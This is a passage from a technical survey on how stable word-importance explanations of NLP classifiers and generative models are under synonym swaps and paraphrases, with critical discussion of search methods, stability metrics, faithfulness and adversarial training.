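A swap that wrecks the sentence should count for less than one that a reader would barely notice. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues build this into their measure by dividing the change in the scores by the change in the text. Let $r$ be the Pearson correlation between the old and new scores, and $c$ the cosine similarity between the sentence encoder's numbers for the two texts. Both lie between −1 and 1, so each is first converted into a distance between 0 and 1:

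$$k=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{(1-r)/2}{(1-c)/2},$$

where the maximum is over all permitted versions $\tilde x$ with the same predicted label. A high $k$ means that a small change in the text caused a large change in the scores, so the method is unstable on that text.

For "hit the delete key", the correlation was −0.05, so the scores changed by $(1+0.05)/2=0.525$. The published text similarity, already on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98, so the text changed by 0.02. Dividing the change in the scores by the change in the text gives a $k$ of about 26. Ivankay and colleagues report 30, calculated from unrounded values. For "newspaper the delete key", the correlation was 0.60 and the text similarity 0.80, so $k$ is $0.20/0.20=1$, or 1.1 before rounding. "Hit" is much better evidence of instability than "newspaper", both by this measure and by common sense.

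When the two texts are close, a small difference in similarity changes $k$ a lot. A published similarity of 0.98 could be rounded from anything between 0.975 and 0.985, and $k$ goes from 21 to 35 over this range. The measure also depends entirely on the sentence encoder. Chiang and Lee showed that replacing a word with its antonym barely changes an encoder's similarity score, so a swap that reverses the meaning could get a high $k$.

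The program that produced "hit", TransformerExplanationAttack, takes 15 candidates per word from a small version of BERT, a masked language model, and otherwise works much like TextExplanationFooler. It chooses the swap that moves the scores most and calculates $k$ only afterwards, so it can miss a swap that changes the text less and has a higher $k$. Ivankay and colleagues compared the two programs on the same five datasets, with 16 combinations of model and scoring method on most of them. The new program found larger changes in the scores while keeping the text more fluent. Averaged over different shares of replaced words, its $k$ was typically 30–50% higher, or 50–150% higher when they measured the change in the text by the relative increase in perplexity.

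A fluent substitution can still change the meaning. In the headline about the football player Ben Roethlisberger, the new program replaced "week" with "playoffs" and "streak" with "steelers", which gives "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". This reads far better than "hoodwink at the zou", and the text similarity was 0.97. But the Steelers are Roethlisberger's own team, so the headline now has him playing against them. In another example, about wireless chips, the label stayed the same but the classifier's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.95, so a test that limits the change in the output would exclude this case.

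*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* reached the opposite conclusion. It describes BERT's suggestions as often unrelated to the original word and uses counter-fitted embeddings instead. Both conclusions are reasonable, because embeddings don't take the rest of the sentence into account, while a masked model predicts words that fit the sentence without using the word being replaced. A tester could combine the two methods by taking candidates from the embeddings and keeping only those to which a language model assigns a high probability in that position.

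### Leaving the top words alone

Sinha and colleagues and Ivankay and colleagues both replace the most important words first. This makes the search effective, but it also changes the evidence on which the prediction rests. If "tedious" is the main reason for a negative label, replacing it with even a good synonym changes that reason. The replaced word also counts as lost from a list of top words unless the measure accounts for synonyms. Burger and colleagues recommend this correction, especially for results from simple searches.

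XAIFooler, a search program that Burger, Chen and Le published in 2023, avoids the problem by never replacing the top-ranked words. It protects the top five in film reviews, the top three in descriptions of symptoms and the top two in tweets. It can replace up to 10% of the remaining words, or up to three if that is more, and it searches for the lowest rank-biased overlap between the old and new LIME scores. In one example, a patient describes a skin rash and joint pain. The program replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently", and "joint" fell from third place to eleventh. The classifier diagnosed peptic ulcers both times, which is odd for a rash. This is a much better example of instability than most, because both swaps are fair and neither involves a symptom.

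The search had a modest average effect on film reviews. For DistilBERT, it lowered the top-5 overlap to 0.75, compared with 0.83 from noise alone. For both BERT and RoBERTa, it lowered the overlap to 0.72. Noise alone gave 0.83 for BERT and 0.82 for RoBERTa, and random swaps gave 0.80 and 0.78.

The effect looks larger when measured by how many places the top words moved. For DistilBERT, the figure was 4.9 for reruns, 5.9 for random swaps and 10.4 for the search. The instability therefore persisted even with the top words protected, as the search roughly doubled the movement that noise causes. An overlap measure misses much of this movement because it took place within the top five.

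The text became less fluent here too, even though the program replaced few words. Average perplexity for DistilBERT rose from 33 to 67 on film reviews, from 12 to 47 on descriptions of symptoms and from 167 to 359 on tweets. Random swaps raised it further, to 71, 78 and 618. Some of the damage from random swaps must therefore come from worse substitutes, and a fairer set of random synonyms might change the scores less.

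Burger and Walter argue that a tester should find the fewest swaps that produce a given level of change. A method that fails after one swap is less stable than one that fails after five, and every extra swap risks changing the text's meaning. Since a greedy search isn't designed to keep the number of swaps low, they tested a genetic algorithm. It starts with ten altered versions of the text. In each of up to ten rounds, it discards the worse half, combines parts of the remaining versions and makes more random replacements.

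Burger and Walter used about twenty texts per setting. On descriptions of symptoms, the genetic search pushed rank-biased overlap with $p=0.5$ below 50% for half of the texts, compared with 22% for the greedy search. With a weighted Jaccard index and a threshold of 60%, the genetic search needed at least three swaps to succeed, and the greedy search needed at least six. On tweets the results were mixed, and the genetic search took about 250% longer. These results confirm that greedy searches miss some harmful swaps, although each text accounts for about five percentage points.

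A person can also check single swaps quickly. In a patient's description that begins "I've been feeling really sick", the greedy search changed "a lot" to "a batches", while the genetic search changed "really" to "truly". In a description of a rash, the greedy search changed "knees" to "hips", while the genetic search changed "covered" to "encompassed". The greedy search did better on a tweet, where it changed "good job" to "nice job" and the genetic search changed "hit" to "strike". The automatic filters failed to remove "batches" and "hips", but a tester can reject both at a glance.

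Replacing "really" with "truly", as fair a substitution as any, lowered the rank-biased overlap to 49%. With $p=0.5$, the overlap can't exceed 50% once a different word comes first, so 49% means that the top word lost first place and almost nothing else changed. If the two leading words had similar scores in the original text, another run of LIME on that text could have produced the same change.

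## Testing ordinary paraphrases and generative models

An average-case test measures how much the scores typically change under paraphrases chosen without regard to their effect on the scores. The random swaps in the worst-case studies were a crude version of this test, because few of the candidate replacements were good synonyms. With a generative model, the tester also has to choose which part of an answer to explain, and a paraphrased prompt may produce a different answer.

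### Ordinary rewording of a classifier's input

In *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*, Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) compared synonyms with other kinds of noise. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2 medium and OPT-350M to classify sentiment or detect hate speech. GPT-2 and OPT are generative models, but here they only assigned labels. The seven kinds of noise included synonyms, typing errors, masked words and "leetspeak", which turns "intelligent" into "ln7311193n7". For each kind, the researchers calculated the average Pearson correlation between the word scores for the original text and those for a version with 5% noise.

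Synonyms and typing errors were among the kinds of noise that least affected the models' accuracy and most of the scoring methods. Integrated gradients was the most stable method on BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, while SmoothGrad was more stable on GPT-2 and OPT. SmoothGrad was one of the least stable methods on BERT in the worst-case tests of Yang and colleagues, so a ranking of methods on one model may not hold for another. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that model size explains the difference. However, GPT-2 and OPT, unlike the other three, also process text only from left to right, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

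Synonyms may have had a mild effect partly because some words had no synonym and stayed unchanged. The synonyms also varied in quality. In the published example, "an artful intelligent film" became "an disingenous sound film" [sic], which does not express the same praise.

A more recent test uses a measure that is easy to misread. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, computed word scores with SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values. Their "explanation stability score" takes all pairs of texts with the same label and averages the cosine similarity of their score lists $a$ and $b$:

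$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{pairs}}\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Higher values mean more similar scores. But the pairs consist of different texts, such as two positive reviews of different films, and never of a text and its own paraphrase. They calculated this number once for the original texts and once for versions in which each word had a 20% chance of being replaced by a WordNet synonym. These are the results on the test data:

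| Model | Film sentences, original | Film sentences, reworded | Long reviews, original | Long reviews, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.149 | 0.134 |
| RoBERTa | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.189 | 0.170 |
| DistilBERT | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

The scores of the reworded texts are therefore slightly less similar to one another than those of the originals. The ESS doesn't measure how much any one text's scores changed. Suppose two positive reviews both have scores of (1, 0), and after rewording both have (0, 1). The ESS is 1 both times, although the most important word changed in each review. The low values in the table also don't necessarily indicate a problem, because two reviews can praise a film with different words in different places. The paper doesn't explain how it matches scores that belong to different words.

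Sakib and colleagues conclude that DistilBERT's explanations were more robust to paraphrasing. Its ESS fell by the smallest absolute amount, but it also started near zero. Relative to its starting value, DistilBERT's ESS fell by 23% on film sentences and 15% on long reviews (using unrounded figures), compared with 10–14% for BERT and about 10% for RoBERTa. The study also limited SHAP to 100 model evaluations per text, which is very few for a long review, and did not rerun it on unchanged texts to measure how much of the drop was sampling noise.

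### Explaining a single word

The simplest output to explain in a generative model is one token. In 2021, Ding and Koehn explained single-token predictions from a transformer, an LSTM and a QRNN, which is a faster relative of the LSTM. They used pairs of similar sentences from hand-built templates, such as "The grandmother examined the grandson for injuries because" and "The aunt examined the groom for injuries because". For both sentences, the scores should explain why the model predicts a feminine pronoun next.

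A next-word prediction depends on many things. After "At the polling station people", the subject "people" makes a plural verb likely, while "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". Ding and Koehn isolated one of these influences by replacing each model's final layer with a small classifier that only chooses between singular and plural, or between masculine and feminine. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the scores of paired sentences, for cases where the model chose the correct grammatical number or the feminine pronoun.

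| Method | Transformer, number | Transformer, gender | LSTM, number | LSTM, gender | QRNN, number | QRNN, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The correlations are often low even though nobody searched for harmful swaps in these tests. The best method depends on the model, as in the study of noisy text. Even a small change to the model can change the correlation considerably. When Ding and Koehn compressed the QRNN from four layers to three, the correlation for integrated gradients rose from 0.45 to 0.73 on number and from 0.50 to 0.89 on gender.

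Scores can also be consistent without making sense. On the gender sentences, gradient times input was the most consistent method for the QRNN, but the noun it scored highest matched the gender of the predicted pronoun in only 24% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Explaining a whole answer

Users of a chatbot usually want to know why it gave an answer, not why it chose one token. If the answer $r$ to a prompt $p$ has $T$ tokens, its log-probability is the sum

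$$\log P(r\mid p)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(r_t\mid p,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

The tester computes it by feeding the finished answer back into the model and reading off the probability of each token, so the model doesn't generate any new text. For gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values, a prompt word's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the answer's individual tokens. The same is true of LIME if every token uses the same random deletions. Gradient norms don't add up this way, because gradients that point in opposite directions cancel when added, but their lengths don't.

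The total can hide a prompt word's effect on individual answer tokens. A word that scores 2 for one token and −2 for the next has a total of 0, even though it strongly affected both. Unlikely tokens can also dominate the total, since raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to the log-probability, as much as raising another's from 0.5 to 1. Dividing the total by the answer length $T$ makes answers of different lengths easier to compare and leaves the ranking of the prompt words unchanged. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* uses such an average to compute gradient scores for unsafe replies by Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B.

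Holding the answer fixed also removes indirect influence. Suppose a model answers "Paris, the capital of France". Once "Paris" is given, the model can easily predict the rest, so the prompt words that led to "Paris" get low scores for the rest of the answer. These scores are reasonable if the tester wants to know what each token depended on directly, but they understate how much of the answer those prompt words determined.

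*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* defines a score for whole answers directly:

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{P(r\mid p_{-i})}.$$

The denominator is the probability of the same answer when the token in position $i$ is unknown. It is an average over every token in the vocabulary, with more weight on those that fit the rest of the prompt. This average doesn't depend on the token that is actually in position $i$, so replacing that token with a one-token synonym changes the score at position $i$ by exactly as much as it changes the log-probability of the answer. Occlusion has the same property for the swapped word. The scores of the other words may change by different amounts.

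To check these scores, the same study replaced each prompt token with likely alternatives and had the models answer again. The models gave their original answer less often when the replaced token had a large positive or negative score. This suggests that the scores identify tokens whose replacement affects the answer, at least for these seven prompts and models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

### When the paraphrase changes the answer

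A generative model can change its output in far more ways than a classifier, which has only a few labels and usually keeps the same one when a text is reworded. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B had to count repeated tokens. Given five wordings of the same instruction, it answered 14 once, 8 twice and 10, the correct number, twice. A difference between the heat maps for "14" and "10" is not evidence that the importance scores are unstable, just as it wouldn't be if a classifier's label had flipped.

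Paraphrasing a prompt often changes only the wording of the answer. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, a prompt about the Cassini space probe began with the label "Passage". When the label was changed to "Sentence", Llama-3.2-1B still gave the year 1997, but its response was more coherent and most of its tokens were different. A score for the whole response would partly reflect which prompt words led to the new wording.

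When a paraphrase changes the model's answer, a tester has two options. The first is to keep only paraphrases that produce the same answer, either word for word or in the part that matters, such as the year. Prompts whose answers stay the same after rewording may also have more stable scores, which would make the sample easier, so the results should include the share of paraphrases discarded. The second option is to keep the original answer $r$ and compute its scores under both prompts, even if the model would now write something else. This makes the two heat maps comparable, but the one for the paraphrase may explain an answer that the model would never have given to that prompt.

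It is safest to require both that the two prompts produce the same answer and that its log-probability is nearly the same under each. The tolerance needs some thought for long answers, because a difference of 0.02 per token adds up to 1 over 50 tokens, which means that one prompt makes the answer 2.7 times as likely as the other does.

Grammar can cause a mismatch too. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which proposes a scoring method for generative models, tests it by turning active sentences into passive ones. It aligns the words of the two versions and calculates the Spearman correlation between their scores for the final token. HETA did better than the methods it was compared with. But making a sentence passive can change the final token, as when "the dog chased the cat" becomes "the cat was chased by the dog". This kind of test needs sentences in which the word to be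 explained stays the same.

### Results for prompts and conversations

Some recent studies score larger units than words. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a method called RISE that scores blocks of a prompt, such as an instruction, a retrieved passage or the user's question. A block $C_i$ gets credit for what it adds about the next token $\hat T$ beyond what the other blocks already provide:

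$$\mathrm{RISE}_i=\frac{I(C_i;\hat T\mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;\hat T\mid C_{\setminus j})},$$

where $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if the other blocks make $C_i$ redundant. If a prompt contains the same instruction twice, both copies get a score of zero, much as occlusion gave almost no credit to either of two redundant words.

Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, mainly with GPT-2. They compared scores only when the model's output stayed the same. The appendix gives these averages, with the standard deviation across examples:

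| Change to the prompt | Rank correlation | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating blocks | 0.74 ± 0.09 | 0.91 ± 0.06 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.69 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.08 |
| Reordering | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.88 ± 0.07 |

The main text reports a much lower rank correlation for RISE than these figures, 0.31, in a comparison on 20 examples where attention had 0.68 and a method that removes one block at a time had 0.81. Three averages of about 0.7 can't combine to 0.31, so the two tables must rest on different data or settings, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The figure of 0.69 is therefore weak evidence that RISE is stable under paraphrasing.

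The top-5 overlap is also less impressive than it looks, because prompts have few blocks. The paper's representative example has only five, so its top five always contains the same blocks. With six blocks, two random choices of five would overlap by 0.83 on average.

Sengupta and colleagues argue that part of the change in ranking is correct, because a paraphrase can change which blocks are redundant. This is right in principle. If a prompt contains the instruction "answer in one word" and the user rewrites the question as "which city, in one word?", the instruction becomes redundant, so its score should fall even though the answer stays the same. However, they infer that this happened in their experiment and don't measure it. Errors in estimating mutual information, which they leave to future work, could also reorder the blocks.

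The turn scores in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* come from MTAG-Probe, a separate model trained to find the user turns, and the passages within them, that led to a chatbot's unsafe reply. The correct answers come from experiments that replaced a turn or passage with something neutral and reran the conversation. F1, which combines the share of marked items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model marks, measures the agreement. The test paraphrased every user turn, about nine per conversation, and left the chatbot's replies as they were:

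| Measure | Original | Paraphrased | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for turns | 61.9 | 46.9 | −15.0 (−21.5 to −8.9) |
| F1 for passages | 91.4 | 88.0 | −3.4 (−6.7 to 0.0) |
| Conversations without evidence in which it marked some | 26.6% | 27.0% | +0.4 (−5.0 to 5.2) |

The study concludes that MTAG-Probe's choice of turns is sensitive to wording, while its choice of passages within a turn is fairly robust. The clear drop for turns fits the low rank correlation between the old and new turn scores mentioned earlier. The result for passages is harder to interpret. In a subset of the test data, 82.4% of the labeled characters counted as evidence, so marking every character would give an F1 of 90.4 there. If the proportion is similar in the full test data, MTAG-Probe was barely better than this before paraphrasing and slightly worse after it. In that case, its passage score had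 little room to fall, so the small drop is weak evidence of robustness.

The drop for turns may not all be error either. The replies stayed fixed, so nobody checked whether the chatbot would still have replied unsafely to the paraphrased messages. If milder wording would have led to a safe reply, a lower score for that turn would be correct.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because, as Sengupta and colleagues point out, their providers typically don't give access to attention weights or the probability of a chosen answer, so researchers use models they can run themselves. Even on those models, the two studies with paraphrased prompts scored blocks or turns rather than individual words. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* computed gradient scores on a model with 32 billion parameters, but it paraphrased the conversations only for MTAG-Probe. These studies therefore leave open how much an ordinary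 paraphrase changes word scores in a large current model.

### Setting up a test

The first step is to get fair paraphrases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) has a procedure worth copying, although it tests models' answers, not importance scores. A language model rewrote each of 285 prompts once, under instructions to keep every fact, number and option and to add nothing. Two judges checked the rewrites, and the researchers dropped any that either judge rejected, which left 262. They didn't repair rejected rewrites or select any by how the tested models answered. The same rule for a test of importance scores is to settle the set of paraphrases before anyone looks at a heat map.

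The next decision is how many prompts and paraphrases to use. Let $N$ be the number of prompts and $m$ the number of paraphrases of each. If the similarity of the scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$ between prompts and $\sigma_w$ between paraphrases of the same prompt, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nm}} .$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.15 and the test uses 500 paraphrases in total. With 25 prompts and 20 paraphrases of each, the standard error is 0.031. It falls to 0.016 with 100 prompts and five paraphrases of each, and to 0.009 with 500 prompts and one paraphrase of each. For estimating the average alone, using more prompts is better than using more paraphrases of each.

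A single paraphrase, however, can't show whether the scores for a particular prompt are reliable, and even five give only a rough idea. If the scores stay stable under all five, up to 45% of the possible paraphrases could still disrupt them, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they stay stable under 20, that limit falls to 14%. A sensible plan is to test about five paraphrases for each of at least 100 prompts, and 20 or more for a few of the most important prompts.

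The test also needs a control in which the prompt stays the same. For LIME and sampled Shapley values, this means repeated runs, as described earlier. Methods without random sampling need a short check too, because *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* reports that log-probabilities can vary between runs on a graphics processor even when the prompt and the answer are identical. The tester should also calculate the overlap that random scores would give. When a prompt has only six blocks, even random scores give a high top-5 overlap, so a result of 0.86 means little.

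Testers should group related prompts when calculating the margin of error. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* drew its 262 prompts from only 34 basic situations, so it calculated its 95% intervals by resampling whole situations. Treating all 262 prompts as independent would probably have made the intervals too narrow.

Studies should report the spread of similarity across prompts as well as the average. An average similarity of 0.8 could mean that every prompt is near 0.8, or that four fifths are at 1 and the rest at 0. In the second case, most heat maps are fine but some are useless, and a user needs to know which. The tenth percentile, or the share of prompts whose top word changed by more than the control would explain, distinguishes the two cases.

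## Deciding whether the model or the scoring method changed

Suppose that the synonyms were fair, that reruns ruled out sampling noise, and that a swap still moved the importance scores. Either the scoring method gave a different account of the same behaviour, or the model relied on different words and the scores correctly showed it. Studies that blame the method argue roughly as follows:

1. The two texts mean the same.
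2. The model treats them the same way.
3. Faithful explanations of the same treatment are the same.
4. The scores for the two texts differ.
5. So the scores for at least one of the texts are not faithful.

Scores are faithful to the degree that they reflect what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They found that much of the literature depends on the "prediction assumption", which holds that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They left it to later work to decide whether the assumption is true.

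### Whether the texts have to mean the same

In one example from Yin and colleagues, the search altered a news item about a company buying a stake in nine shopping malls, changing "general motors" to "comprehensive motors" and "billion" to "trillion". BERT's output changed by 0.00, but the rank correlation between the word importance scores before and after the substitutions was only 0.317. The scores were computed with DeepLIFT, a method related to integrated gradients.

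These two texts are not synonymous, but a classifier that separates business from world news may well treat "billion" and "trillion" alike. If it does, faithful scores should barely change, because faithfulness concerns only what the model did. So the argument doesn't require the texts to mean the same thing. Shared meaning is only a reason to expect that the model treats two texts alike, and that expectation needs its own evidence.

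The claim that the scores differ also needs checking, because some similarity measures count every synonym as a lost word. Burger and colleagues point out that a replaced word can also actually drop out of the explanation, which usually means it has lost importance.

### Same label, different reasons

An unchanged label after a synonym substitution is weak evidence that the model's reasoning is unchanged. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, note that a classifier with two labels would give the same label half the time even if its reasoning were completely random. They argue that studies of unstable scores have ignored this, and that the model's reasoning, not just the scores, may have changed.

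To show that synonym substitution can change which words a model relies on, Ju and colleagues needed a model whose evidence they could see without a scoring method. They trained a model with two parts, an extractor that selects words from the full text and a classifier that receives only those words. On SST-2's film-review sentences, the extractor selected 20% of the words, or about four in an average sentence, and the model reached 85.6% accuracy. They then searched for synonyms that changed the selection as much as possible while the label stayed the same.

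With 10% of the words replaced, the old and new selections had an average F1 of 0.32, so they shared about a third of their words. In 31.8% of the sentences, the two selections had no word in common, even when a synonym counted as the word it replaced. With 20% replaced, that share rose to 50.5%. In these cases the classifier gave the same label based on completely different evidence, so unchanged importance scores would have been wrong.

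This result proves that an unchanged label doesn't guarantee that a classifier is still using the same evidence. It doesn't prove that ordinary classifiers switch evidence this often, because the search targeted the worst case and didn't limit the change in confidence. The extractor must also either keep or drop each word, so a small change in its weighting of the words can swap one for another. BERT, by contrast, processes every word, so its reliance on each can shift gradually.

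Evidence from larger models is less dramatic. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traces circuits, the connections inside a model that matter most for a task, in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The models rated texts on qualities such as grammar. When the researchers reworded the instruction, the old and new circuits overlapped about as much as circuits traced from two halves of the same data. On one task in Qwen, the overlap was 74.9%, compared with 65–70% for the two halves and under 5% for random circuits. The model seems to have handled both instructions similarly.

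These circuits describe a whole task, however, while a heat map explains one text. *Query Circuits* (2025) studies circuits for single queries. For one randomly chosen query, it compared the circuits for the original wording, its paraphrases and the task in general, each with 500 connections. Only 66 connections appeared in all of them.

Researchers find circuits by scoring connections and keeping the top ones, so a circuit can be unstable for the same reasons as a heat map. This makes circuits an uncertain standard for judging word scores. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) adds that two different circuits may carry out the same procedure.

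### Whether the same treatment has only one faithful explanation

A model never processes two different texts in exactly the same way, because their embeddings differ. The argument therefore depends on a stronger claim, that texts processed in nearly the same way have nearly the same faithful explanation. The toy model from earlier, which outputs the larger of two numbers, is a counterexample. Its gradient flipped when "exasperating" replaced "tedious", yet both gradients are correct, because they describe how a tiny change to each embedding would affect the output, and that effect did change. They are unfaithful only if a reader takes them to show which words the output was based on.

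Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that an explanation is an approximation that leaves out information, so it must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one. They conclude that a single failure proves little, and that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. This seems right, but leaving out information doesn't by itself explain instability. It should more often make an explanation stay the same when the model's reasoning changes than make it change when the reasoning stays the same.

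*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more favourable to stability tests. It argues that without robustness, conflicting interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist, and that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. This is a fair reason to prefer stable methods, other things being equal.

### Keeping the output score nearly fixed

Yin and colleagues partly address the objection about labels by limiting how much the output score can change. For BERT, they allowed at most four swaps and a change of at most 0.1 in the probability of the predicted label. They started with the highest-scored word, chose the synonym that changed the ranking most, and then moved on to the next word until they reached either limit.

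A limit of 0.1 on the change in probability is still loose for a confident model. If the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.90, the gap between the logits of two labels shrinks from 6.9 to 2.2, so the evidence for the label is much weaker. A limit on the change in logits would catch this. Two of the published BERT examples also exceed the 0.1 limit, with changes of 0.12 and 0.15, perhaps because the search stopped only after crossing it.

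Yin and colleagues tested 200 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, Yelp reviews and AGNews. They also ran a removal test, which replaces the highest-scored 10% to 50% of the tokens with padding, a meaningless filler token, and measures how far the output falls. A larger fall suggests that the scores found words the model needed. These are the BERT results for the methods covered here and for random scores:

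| Method | SST-2, removal | SST-2, stability | Yelp, removal | Yelp, stability | AGNews, removal | AGNews, stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.850 | 0.273 | 0.798 | 0.251 | 0.843 |
| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.336 | 0.240 | 0.559 | 0.081 | 0.390 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.729 | 0.417 | 0.793 | 0.284 | 0.761 |
| Occlusion | 0.498 | 0.604 | 0.480 | 0.662 | 0.233 | 0.609 |
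| LIME | 0.562 | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.002 | 0.461 | 0.115 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | −0.343 | 0.166 | −0.254 | 0.039 | −0.392 |

The two tests rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Gradient norms are the most stable but do only moderately well on the removal test, while LIME does best on removal and is the least stable of the real methods on Yelp and AGNews. If both tests measured faithfulness, their rankings should agree more closely.

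Some of LIME's instability must be sampling noise. According to the appendix, Yin and colleagues chose the number of altered texts per explanation from 100, 200, 500 and 800. An average Yelp review has 120 tokens, so with 100 altered texts LIME would have to estimate more weights than it has outputs. LIME's stability was also lowest on Yelp, which has the longest texts, and highest on SST-2, which has the shortest.

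The random scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the change could be noise. Two unrelated rankings have an average correlation of zero, but the search brought it down to −0.254 on Yelp, presumably because it kept the worst of many random draws. Chance alone therefore lowered the correlation by about 0.25. If the swaps had no effect on LIME, two runs on the same review would have to correlate at between 0 and 0.26 to produce its result of 0.002. The range is 0.12 to 0.51 on AGNews and 0.46 to 0.80 on SST-2. With so few samples, such figures are possible on all three datasets, but Yin and colleagues report no reruns to check this. Yang and colleagues, who also tested BERT on film reviews, found LIME the most stable of five methods, although they allowed only one swap.

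### Why the removal test can't settle it

LIME also has a built-in advantage on the removal test. Yin and colleagues fitted LIME's weights to predict the model's output when word embeddings were set to zero, and the test removed words in a very similar way, by replacing them with padding.

Ju and colleagues show how much the similarity between a scoring method and the test used to evaluate it matters. They compared three methods on SST-2 with a BERT classifier, and each came first on the test that resembled it. When the test deleted the top words, the method that computes scores by deleting single words did best, with an average fall in the output of 0.541 against 0.477 and 0.466 for the others. When the test replaced the top words with words suggested by BERT, the method that computes scores from such replacements did best, with 0.391 against 0.378 and 0.324. The third method, which computes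 scores with padding, did best when the test padded the unimportant words.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already put this in mathematical form. Let $\Phi$ be the scores, $f$ the model's output and $I$ a random change to the input $x$. They define the infidelity of the scores as

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big],$$

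the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how much each change lowers the output. If the changes remove one word at a time, the scores with the lowest infidelity give occlusion. Tiny changes to single numbers give the gradient, and removing random sets of words with suitable probabilities gives Shapley values. Each method is the most faithful one for its own kind of change.

### Why stability alone proves little

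A method that gives the first word of every text a score of 1 and every other word 0 would be perfectly stable under any synonym swap, but it would carry no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that a constant explanation is the least sensitive to changes in the input. They therefore recommend measuring sensitivity together with infidelity.

The high stability of gradient norms is somewhat suspicious. If they depend mainly on the pretrained part of the model, as the results of Zafar and colleagues suggested, they may change little when synonyms are swapped because they reflect little of what the classifier learned about its task. Gradient norms perform moderately well in word-removal tests, which fits this explanation, although they clearly do better than random scores.

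Scores can even stay the same when the model's basis for a label changes. In the toy model, replacing "dull" with a much weaker synonym left the integrated gradients scores unchanged, although the model had lost its second reason for the label.

### Models hardened against synonyms

Ju and colleagues suggest testing scoring methods on models that synonyms can't easily fool, since such a model is more likely to process the original and altered texts in the same way. One way to get such a model is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered texts that fooled it, paired with the correct labels.

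Sinha and colleagues had included a BERT model trained this way, partly because they didn't know whether unstable scores were the fault of the model or of the scoring method. The table gives the average rank correlations after their search by L2 distance, with up to 10% of the words changed:

| Texts and method | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Adversarially trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
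| AG News, integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| IMDB, integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| SST-2, LIME | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| AG News, LIME | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The hardened model had the least stable scores in four of the five comparisons, even though its confidence held up better than DistilBERT's. After four swaps on SST-2, its average confidence was still 0.91, compared with 0.82 for DistilBERT.

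Sinha and colleagues didn't test an ordinary BERT, so their results don't show that adversarial training made the scores less stable. Chen and Ji (2022) tested both kinds of model in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*. They measured the Kendall correlation between integrated gradients scores for original texts and for versions altered to flip the label. On SST-2, the correlation was 0.35 for ordinary BERT and 0.33 after adversarial training. On AG News, it fell from 0.39 to 0.25 with one search program but was nearly unchanged with another, at 0.28 before and 0.29 after. On a dataset of questions, it rose with one program and fell with the other.

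Adversarial training thus had no consistent effect on stability, and the gap between DistilBERT and the adversarially trained BERT on SST-2 may come mostly from the difference between DistilBERT and BERT. The training also made the model barely more robust on SST-2 in Chen and Ji's experiment, where accuracy on the altered texts rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%, compared with 12% to 31% on AG News.

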